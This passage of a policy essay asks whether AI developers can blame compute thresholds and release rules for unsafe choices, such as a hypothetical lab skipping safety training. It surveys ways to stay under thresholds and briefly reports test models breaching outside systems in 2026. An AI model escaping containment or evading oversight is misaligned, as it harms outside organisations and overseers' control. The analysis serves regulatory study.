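# Blaming AI developers for unsafe outcomes that regulation made rational

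## What blame requires and how a rule creates an incentive

Since the mid-2020s, governments have regulated the most capable AI models mainly through duties that apply above a certain amount of training computation, duties that start when a company puts a model on the market, and rules on who pays for harm afterwards. Each of these changes how much a company's options cost, and sometimes the cheaper option is less safe. If a company takes the cheaper option and its model then hurts people, it may reply that it chose rationally under the rules it faced and that whoever wrote them is at fault. This reply is the rational-response defence. The developer who offers it is the firm, not its employees, and the rule-maker it blames is a legislature, a regulator or a standards body.

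One can construct an example from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, this count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers use this further training partly to teach models to refuse dangerous requests.

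A hypothetical lab has yearly revenue of $600 million and has never trained a model above the compute threshold. Its new model has used 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The safety staff ask for one more round of training, at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so that the model stops helping people break into computer networks. That would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, above the threshold, so the lab would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and report to the state every three months on risks from its internal use of the model. The managers skip the round. Some months after release, an extortion gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems, and two patients die.

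The example applies a real counting rule to a hypothetical lab. It may overstate the incentive the rule creates, since much of what SB 53 requires is paperwork and its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Skipping safety training is also only one of several ways to stay under a threshold. Still, the example shows the defence in its simplest form, because the managers knew which course was safer and the rule made that course more expensive.

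### Responsibility, wrongs and excuses

People who ask who is responsible for the two deaths may be asking about causes, blame or the law. Causal responsibility concerns what brought the deaths about. A driver who has an unforeseeable seizure and hits a cyclist is causally responsible for the injury, but nobody would blame him. Moral responsibility here concerns who deserves blame, as the driver would if he had hit the cyclist because he was reading his messages. Legal responsibility concerns whom a court or regulator can punish or make pay. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for the damage its delivery driver does on his rounds, even if the employer was not careless.

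In the hospital case, the gang caused the deaths. The missing training round helped to cause them if it would have made the model refuse, and the threshold helped to cause the decision to skip that round. The developer is therefore right that the rule played a part. That does not show that the rule-maker deserves blame. Even if the rule-maker does, the developer may deserve it too, because two parties can both be to blame for one harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the text of the amending bill from the New York State Senate, preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm. Developers can therefore make this argument in court, but their right to make it is not a reason to accept it.

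Blame also requires wrongdoing. A man who smashes his neighbour's window out of spite has done wrong. If he smashes it to reach a child in a burning room, he has a justification, which means the act was not wrong, all things considered. If he smashes it in a delirium caused by a medicine that nobody could have expected to affect him that way, the act was wrong but he has an excuse. A person or firm is blameworthy when it has done wrong and has no adequate excuse.

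A developer can offer "the rules made this the rational choice" as a justification or an excuse. The justification is that a firm may properly do whatever is most profitable within the law. The excuse is that the lab should have run the training round but was under so much pressure that blaming it would be unfair. A developer cannot consistently offer both for the same act, because the excuse admits the wrong that the justification denies. The two also need different evidence, so a developer that switches between them can make its defence look better supported than it is.

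Philosophers since Aristotle have held that blame requires knowledge and control. The agent must have known what it was doing, or have been at fault for not knowing, and the act must have been up to it. Many add that the agent must have had a fair chance to do otherwise, a condition that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made central to his account of excuses. The lab knew, because its staff had told it. (Had it avoided testing the model so as not to find out, its ignorance would have been its own fault.) It controlled its training runs, though not the gang. The incentive helps the defence only on the third condition, because an expensive duty makes the safer course harder to take but doesn't hide it or put it out of reach. The lab could have run the round and accepted the duties, or held the model back.

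### The firm and the people in it

All of this treats the lab as something that knows things and makes choices. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this way of speaking in *Group Agency* (2011). They count an organisation as an agent if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. Voting alone does not ensure this consistency, so the organisation needs its own decision procedure.

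Suppose a firm's policy is to run the extra round if the model is dangerous in an intruder's hands and the round would fix that. Three managers must settle whether both are true. Ana believes both. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but the round would be useless. Chloe thinks the round would work but sees little danger. A majority accepts each premise, yet only Ana wants the round. If the managers vote directly on whether to run it, they reject it, and the firm contradicts its own findings. If they vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, the firm runs a round that two of its three managers opposed, so the decision belongs to the firm in a way that it doesn't belong to most of its managers.

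List and Pettit hold that such an agent is fit to bear responsibility when it faces a choice with something morally at stake, can understand and weigh the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. A company with a board, a risk committee and a file of test results can meet those conditions. There is also a practical argument for blaming companies, which is that if only individuals can deserve blame, nobody is to blame for the whole of a harm that grows out of many small failings. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because the law required the prosecution to show that one sufficiently senior person was individually guilty, and it could not. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen,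 Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this "problem of many hands" among the known barriers to accountability for AI, along with scapegoating and owners who take the benefits of a system while disclaiming its harms.

The main objection to blaming a firm is that it cannot feel blame. It has no conscience beyond those of its staff, and the burden of a fine falls on shareholders, employees and customers, many of whom had no part in the decision. This objection is serious if blame is an appeal to someone's feelings, but weaker if blame is a demand for an answer. Nguyen and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. They argue that an AI system cannot fill that role, since nobody can sue it,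 imprison it or make it feel remorse. A company cannot go to prison or feel remorse either, but people can sue it and demand its reasons, and it can change its procedures in response. That seems to be enough for the kind of blame at issue here. A reader who disagrees can take "the developer is to blame" as shorthand for blaming the people who run it. Most of the argument still holds on that reading, though the ferry case does not.

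Blaming the firm leaves open who inside it deserves blame, because the conditions apply to each person separately. An executive who read the test results and overruled the safety staff meets all of them. An engineer who wrote the memo asking for the extra round and was overruled probably does not, but one who toned down the results might. How much an engineer could have done also depends on legal protection. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer (one that has trained a model above the line, or begun to) from retaliating against its risk staff for warning the state attorney general of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. By skipping the round, the managers kept the lab below the line, so it is not a frontier developer and its engineers lack the protection that would have made it safer to object.

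### Rational and reasonable

A firm's choice is rational if it best serves the firm's own aims, given its options and their payoffs. The choice is reasonable if it gives due weight to the people it puts at risk. The philosopher W. M. Sibley drew this distinction in 1953, and John Rawls later relied heavily on it. The rational-response defence shows at most that a choice was rational.

Some invented numbers show how the two come apart. Let *c* be what the training round costs the lab, $1 million. Let *L* be the loss that the lab itself expects if it skips the round, in damages and lost customers multiplied by their probability: $2 million. Let *D* be the cost of the duties that the round would trigger, $5 million, and *H* the expected harm to everyone outside the lab, $40 million. Without the rule the lab compares $1 million with $2 million and runs the round. With the rule it compares $6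 million with $2 million and skips it. The rule has created the incentive because

*c* < *L* < *c* + *D*.

Whether skipping was reasonable depends on how *c* + *D* compares with *H*. On these figures, $6 million against $40 million, skipping was unreasonable, though money is a crude measure of the weight that people's lives deserve. The comparison may even be too favorable to the lab, since its $5 million would have paid for disclosures of some use to the public.

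The inequality also provides a check on the lab's defence. If *L* had been below *c*, the lab would have skipped the round with or without the rule, and its claim that regulation made the choice rational would be false. If *H* had been below *c* + *D*, skipping might have been reasonable too, and the lab would have a partial justification. The hard cases are those in which the rule changed the lab's decision but the decision was still unreasonable. Outsiders will seldom know *c*, *L* or *D* precisely, and the developer, which knows them best, has an interest in how they are estimated.

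### Rules that require, reward or fail to forbid

How much of the blame a rule can share depends on whether it requires the unsafe act, rewards it, or merely fails to forbid it. A privacy statute would require the act if it ordered developers to delete all user logs within a day and a lab thereby lost the records it used to spot attackers. The training threshold in the hospital case rewards the act. A mere failure to forbid can arise under SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack that kills two patients and does modest damage falls outside that definition, so the Act would neither require nor encourage even a developer well above the threshold to address such attacks in its framework.

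We can tell these relations apart by asking what would change if the rule were repealed. Repealing the privacy statute would make keeping the logs lawful again. Repealing the threshold would remove the lab's reason for skipping the round. But repealing SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would leave a developer that ignored smaller attacks with the same reasons to ignore them, probably cost or competition.

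The defence is strongest where the rule requires the unsafe act, because the rule-maker chose that act and the developer could avoid it only by breaking the law or leaving the business. Even then, one would expect the developer to warn the rule-maker and limit the damage where it can. Where the rule rewards the act, the developer could lawfully have taken the safer course, and the strength of the defence depends largely on how much the developer would have lost by doing so. Where the rule merely fails to forbid the act, the developer can claim only that it was legal.

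Most of the AI rules at issue reward unsafe conduct or fail to forbid it, rather than require it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require developers to write, publish and report, and a developer can do all of this without doing anything unsafe. The nearest thing to an exception is a clause in SB 53 that makes the Act inapplicable where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a contract could in principle require what the Act would otherwise prohibit. Both legislatures also wrote that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and both provided that the new duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A developer can therefore hardly claim that the legislatures presented disclosure as all the care it owed.

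### The rules at the end of 2026

Only two of the five most important laws, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, impose duties on developers as 2026 ends. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its effective date as January 1, 2026. On September 9, 2026, he signed California's SB 813 and a companion bill on the registration of auditors. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors but does not require developers to hire one. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, an audit under SB 813 will be relevant but not conclusive in a later lawsuit.

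The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) traces the New York law from its signing in December 2025 through its amendment in March 2026, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sorts its duties by size of developer. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois copied much from California and New York, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois added a mandatory yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three states' laws as a de facto national standard.

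Congress could still override state AI laws. No federal statute did so as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, is being revised, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the bill.

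| Rule | What triggers it | What it demands of developers | When it applies | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Placing a model on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; with systemic risk, also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
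| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Report at each release, incident reports within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | Since January 1, 2026 | AGORA, Goodwin |
| California SB 813 | Nothing: audits are voluntary | Nothing | Criteria for approved auditors due by May 1, 2027 | Mondaq |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much as SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | From January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate, National Law Review |
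| Illinois SB 315 | The same two lines | Much as SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Wilson Sonsini, Davis Wright Tremaine |

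## Compute thresholds that can reward less safe choices

Lawmakers use training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. For many large language models the calculation is short, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as

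*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *T*,

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *T* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15.3 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the European threshold of 10²⁵.

### What crossing the line triggers

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and it takes on the testing, risk-reduction, reporting and security duties described earlier. Above the threshold, developers of open-source models also lose their exemptions from some of the documentation duties. California's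 threshold is ten times higher, and its duties are mainly to publish and report.

These duties don't grow gradually with compute in either place. In Europe, a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP carries the same duties as one trained with fifty times as much compute, while a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ normally carries none of the systemic-risk duties. Below the threshold, a lab that adds training pays only for the chips, but the small addition that crosses it brings all the duties at once. This jump gives a lab close to the threshold a reason to stop short of it, though labs far below or far above can ignore it.

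The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations can be overridden in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact warrant it, so staying under does not guarantee that a developer avoids the duties. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

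### What counts toward the total

California and the EU both count more than the main training run. California's total includes later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning and any other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. If a lab generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

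The Commission's guidelines exclude evaluations and simulated attacks from the compute total if they only diagnose, so testing a model for dangerous abilities adds nothing. They also exclude the compute for training reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and for training any larger model from which a developer distils a smaller one. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, however, appears to count, because it changes the parameters. The guidelines do not mention safety training by name, and a developer could argue that teaching refusals adds no capability. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

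A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's indicative test, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An unrelated firm could therefore add 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model trained with 9.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.22 × 10²⁵, without taking on those duties. The original developer would cross the threshold with the same training, even if it hired a contractor, because the Commission treats work done on the developer's behalf as the developer's own.

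### Ways to stay under

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without a matching increase in training compute. Its survey of the law is out of date because it predates SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines. Its estimates of how much training compute these techniques save are more useful, although Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

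In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related ways of reusing a trained model can cut the compute needed for the new model by up to about a factor of ten. Model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training, saves between 20% and 76%. A developer can also use more compute each time someone runs the model, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute this way can substitute for a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute, and the savings can be larger in mathematics and coding.

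Most of this is ordinary engineering. Distilled models are faster and cheaper to run, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, gives the example of Meta, which used a much larger model called Behemoth to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. Developers would distil and reuse models even without thresholds. Fine-tuning is also ordinary, and it is hardly a way around the European or Californian threshold, since both count the compute it uses. It was a plausible loophole under the 2023 US executive order on AI, which didn't make clear whether that compute counted.

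Extra computation at the time of use is harder to classify. Developers use it because it improves answers. It is usually a poor way to avoid regulation, because the developer saves once on training and then pays more for every request, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge. For a company with millions of users, it would be worthwhile only if the avoided regulatory duties were very expensive.

They also describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the compute threshold but never releases. The developer sells only a student model that falls below the threshold. The Commission's counting method makes this easier because it leaves the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total. The approach works less well in California, where training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer. A developer may also have an innocent reason to keep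 the teacher private, since a very large model may cost too much to serve to customers.

Other steps have no obvious technical benefit and make little sense except as ways to avoid the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that partners could split one model's development between separate legal entities. If regulators exempted freely available models from compute counts, a developer could also publish a half-trained model and then resume training it. Dropping a planned round of safety training to stay under the threshold is another such step, and the only one of these that directly makes the model less safe.

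### A safety round that crosses the line

Suppose a lab has trained the 100-billion-parameter model described above, using 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and plans to use another 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for safety training. In one sample calculation, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the safety training would take about 560,000 chip-hours and cost $1.1 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

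If the round counts, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the systemic-risk duties apply. The lab then pays for the round (*c*, in the notation used earlier) and for the duties (*D*), and it can avoid both costs by skipping the round. If the round is exempt, the legal total stays at 9.2 × 10²⁴ and the lab doesn't pay *D*. It still has to decide whether the safety training is worth $1.1 million, but the threshold no longer affects that decision.

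The Commission's treatment of safety measures strengthens the incentive. A developer cannot avoid classification by showing that it has made the model safe, because the Commission holds that the underlying risks remain and need continuous attention. This is reasonable because safeguards can fail. But it means that safety training can push a model over the compute threshold without ever helping it avoid classification.

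Unless the training works only when complete, a lab that skipped the whole round could blame the threshold for only a small part of the omission. The lab has room for 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it exceeds the threshold, so it could run four-fifths of the planned training and remain exempt. The rule gives it a reason to drop the last fifth. Skipping the rest saves only the cost of the chips, which the lab would also save if there were no rule. It could also have left room for the whole round by planning ahead and making its main training run about 2% shorter.

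A smaller round of safety training pushes fewer models over the threshold. If the round needs a fraction *f* of the compute already used, it affects only models that start between 10²⁵/(1 + *f*) and 10²⁵. In the example *f* is about 11%, so the range begins at 9.0 × 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the main run. At 1% the range begins at 9.9 × 10²⁴, and few models will fall inside it. More may do so as developers put more compute into the later stages of training, where they also do much of their safety work.

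The Commission accepts compute estimates that are, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. For a reported 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that margin is about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the compute used in the safety round. A lab willing to deceive the regulator would do better to run the safety training and understate its compute than to skip the training. This would be dishonest, but it would produce a safer model.

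### Telling safety training from capability training

Casper and colleagues propose that regulators let developers exclude from the compute count any activity done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Under this principle, the lab in the example could run its round without the compute counting toward the threshold.

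The word "only" is hard to apply because developers often use the same training to make a model more helpful, better at following instructions and less willing to assist criminals. An exemption also gives them a reason to relabel capability work as safety work, known as "safetywashing". Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report with a justification that an auditor can check. An auditor might, for example, compare the model's scores on capability tests before and after the round of training. The Commission already excludes the compute for such tests from the total.

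Even with a well-run audit, the exemption would remove the incentive only in the clearest cases, because mixed training, which may be the most common kind, would still count toward the threshold. A lab whose refusal training also improved its model's general performance would get no exemption and would face the same jump in duties. It could separate the two kinds of training to qualify, but the separated version might cost more or work less well.

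Pistillo and Villalobos propose ignoring fine-tuning, whatever its purpose, until it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base the figure on a published scaling law in which a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. To reduce the error by 2%, which they take as the smallest reliable improvement, a developer needs 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or about 14.4% more. The safety round in the example adds 11%, so it would not count, and nobody would have to decide whether it qualified as safety training.

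Small amounts of the right training can now add a great deal of capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version that had probably received further training in reasoning and also spent longer on each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute. A 15% allowance would have left that training uncounted. An exemption based on purpose therefore looks better in principle, even though it demands more of regulators.

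### Whether developers have done this

Pistillo and Villalobos, like Casper and colleagues, argue from what developers could do and would have reason to do. Neither paper documents a company that skipped safety work to stay below a threshold. The nearest real case in Casper and colleagues is DeepSeek-V3. Its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of R1, the model from which it had distilled some of V3's abilities. The case shows how much a narrow count can omit, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was trying to escape a legal duty.

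Low training compute doesn't by itself show that a developer was avoiding a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch argued that OpenAI could get more improvement from extra reasoning training on a smaller model than from building a larger one, and that competition left it little time to apply the same methods at a larger scale. This is an outside inference, since OpenAI does not publish its compute totals, but the dates support a commercial explanation over a regulatory one. When GPT-5 came out, Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, and President Trump had already revoked the federal order that used the same 10²⁶ threshold.

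Economists have measured this kind of avoidance among French firms, which become subject to many labour laws when they reach 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, studied these firms between 1995 and 2007 and found too many just below 50 employees and too few just above. It estimated that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. In a 2022 policy brief, Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues argued that much of the cluster came from firms under-reporting their staff numbers. A threshold can evidently change what firms report as well as what they do, and an AI lab with a 30% margin could adjust either.

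The French comparison makes avoidance by AI developers plausible, but it cannot show how common such avoidance is. Researchers cannot yet run the same test on AI models because there are too few of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates from April 2025 of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Even then, outsiders would have to estimate most models' training compute, often with errors larger than the 8% gap between 9.2 × 10²⁴ and the threshold.

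A lab's own records would be better evidence. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main run, monitor it throughout, and document their assumptions. Suppose a lab's first plan included a round of safety training, a later plan left it out, and the total fell just below the threshold. A regulator would then have good grounds to ask why, and an email giving the threshold as the reason would be conclusive.

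### The case for keeping thresholds

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, contrasts compute with the size measures that regulators use for banks. Banks generally want to grow, but AI companies already want to spend less on compute. A threshold gives them another reason to use less, and models below it soon match the abilities of those above it. This is a good argument that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time, but a weaker one that thresholds make developers less safe, because a company can save money by training more efficiently without giving up any safety work.

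Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, replies that regulators need some way to choose which models to test. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would burden small companies, and most of the models tested would pose no such danger. Other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. Epoch AI, writing with staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is subject to these rules, finds that compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability. It still expects the most capable models to come from the developers that use the most compute, and it sees a use for thresholds in choosing which models to scrutinize.

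Leading developers are unlikely to stay near a fixed compute threshold for long, because the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Companies further behind have the most reason to stay below it. The state legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem for later legislation.

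Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Developers would find it harder to stop just short of this moving threshold, because they would have to guess how much compute their rivals were about to use. Honest developers would face the same uncertainty. The European Commission can change its fixed threshold, but Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

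Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive by attaching fewer consequences to crossing the threshold. Transformer proposes that crossing it should lead only to monitoring and tests, with restrictions reserved for models that the tests show to be dangerous. The cost *D* of crossing would then be smaller for a harmless model, so the threshold would turn worthwhile safety training into a loss for fewer labs. A lab that expected its model to fail the tests would still have a strong reason to stay below the threshold.

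## Release rules that leave gaps before and upstream of release

A compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but many of those duties are release rules, which take effect only when the developer puts the model on the market. By then, the lab's engineers may have used the model for months to write code and run experiments, and its testers may have asked it to attack computer networks. Either activity can hurt people outside the lab before the model is released.

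### Internal use and testing

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the EU market. Its recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, also exempt a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The gap is narrower for a model that the developer intends to sell. For example, the duty to notify the Commission can start during training, when the developer learns that the model will cross the compute threshold. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risks from developing it, as well as those from selling and using it. If a model never leaves the lab, its developer can reasonably argue that most of the Act doesn't apply.

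California's rules on internal use are more explicit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood that July, lists two duties. A large developer had to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model before or when it deployed the model. It also had to assess catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around the lab's oversight, and publish the assessments on a schedule it set itself. The bill defined deployment as making the model available to a third party, and excluded access given mainly for development or evaluation. A lab could therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing the release report.

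The law that Newsom signed keeps both duties, though developers now send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments. It doesn't require a developer to finish any particular test before its staff start using a model, or forbid internal use if a test goes badly. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by requiring a safety protocol before training began and banning both the use and release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

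Incident reporting also became narrower. The July 2025 version would have required developers to report any loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage to property. The signed law covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped from a test and wiped a company's customer database, the developer would probably not have to report it as a loss of control.

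Suppose a lab plans to release a new model in five months, and its testers need six weeks to find out whether the model can break out of a restricted network. A release rule lets the lab run this test either before its engineers start using the model or just before release. Testing later is more convenient because the engineers can use the model immediately instead of waiting six weeks, and the release report will still be ready on time.

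A release rule doesn't create the convenience of using an untested model internally. If the legislature repealed the rule, engineers would want the model just as soon, and the lab would have one less reason to test it. By the repeal test used earlier, a release rule usually allows careless internal use but does not reward it. A developer that let its staff use an untested model can say that this was legal, which is the weakest form of the rational-response defence.

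The first of two exceptions concerns the safety staff's time. If the law sets a deadline for the release report but none for checking internal use, a lab with ten testers has a reason to put all ten on the report. The rule then pulls effort away from a real risk, and repealing it might free some testers for the internal checks. But the lab could also hire more testers, and a lab with more than $500 million in revenue would struggle to justify not doing so.

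The other exception is a model that the developer keeps private because release would be expensive. The unreleased "teacher" model described earlier is the obvious candidate, since a lab can profit from the smaller models trained with it. A lab that would have sold the teacher under looser rules, but now runs it internally with fewer checks, has responded to the rule. It is unclear whether this makes anyone less safe, because keeping a powerful model off the market also keeps it away from criminals.

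Models from at least two labs reached outside systems during tests in 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. OpenAI later paused some of its training. The stated causes were misconfiguration and weak containment, and neither company presented its failure as a response to a rule.

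The EU Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to run adversarial tests, but leaves them free to contain those tests properly. A developer therefore could not defend an unsafe test by arguing that the law made it put a model through dangerous exercises. Repealing the testing duty would remove one reason to run such tests, but it would not fix a badly configured network.

As far as the public record shows, nobody has traced any serious harm from AI to a developer's rational response to a rule. This is limited evidence that no such harm has occurred, because regulators have been able to enforce the Californian and European rules for less than a year, and a company's reasons for skipping a test are usually recorded in internal documents that outsiders don't see. Still, a developer that defends itself today by saying it responded rationally to a rule can't cite an established case in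 which that defence was true.

### Promises that a firm writes for itself

California mostly let developers write their own safety standards for release instead of setting them in law. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 bill required developers only to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks, and prescribed no particular standards. A developer had to say how, "if at all", it excluded some models from its framework, and to what extent it would use outside assessors. If it released a model that posed a catastrophic risk, it had to publish its reasons.

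The bill still left the civil penalty blank. Under the signed law, the penalty of up to $1 million also applies when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. A developer that promises more in its framework can therefore break the law in more ways.

Suppose a large developer is considering whether to promise that outside testers will examine every model before its staff use it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that a deadline will lead it to break the promise, and a 50% chance that the attorney general would then find out and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. Without the promise, the expected penalty is zero, whatever the developer does with its models.

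The incentive is therefore real but tiny. Even for a developer at the $500 million revenue line, $100,000 is 0.02% of a year's revenue. A promise to use outside testers might easily earn more than that by reassuring a single large customer. A developer's lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits, in which a broken promise could help show carelessness, and they would have that worry even if SB 53 had no penalties.

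A developer that has already made the promise can change the framework, which is easier than breaking the promise. The July 2025 bill required the developer to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, and the signed law keeps that period. The law does not require the justification to be a good one, although publication puts some pressure on the developer because journalists and rivals will read it, and the law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

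Stricter enforcement could make this worse. If an auditor caught every breach, the expected penalty in the example would double to $200,000, giving the developer a stronger reason not to make the promise. Under the audits that Illinois will require, firms would benefit from writing modest frameworks if auditors only compared each firm's conduct with its own framework, without judging whether the framework was good enough. The California committee had proposed annual audits from 2030, also to check compliance with the developer's own protocols, but the signed law does not include them.

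No public evidence shows that a developer has weakened its framework to avoid these penalties. Developers that have loosened their commitments have cited competition. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later, so its penalties can hardly explain the change. A better test would be to compare the frameworks developers published before and after January 2026 and count the commitments specific enough to check.

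Even if such a study found a decline, it would not show that developers had become less careful, because a firm that the law rewards for promising little can still test every model thoroughly. The harm would be indirect: an engineer who wanted to delay a release could no longer point to a published commitment, and the attorney general would have less to enforce. A developer that skipped a test could truthfully say that the law gave it a reason to leave the test out of its framework, but this would not explain why it skipped the test.

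### A floor on the downstream firm alone

Many AI products pass through at least two firms. An upstream firm builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it into a product, such as a tool that ranks hospital patients by urgency. Suppose a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished tool, because that is what affects patients, but sets none for the model inside it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that this rule can leave the tool less safe than having no minimum.

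The game has two firms, and each wants as much profit as possible. It runs as follows.

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the upstream firm, the downstream firm, both or neither.
2. The firms settle how they will share revenue.
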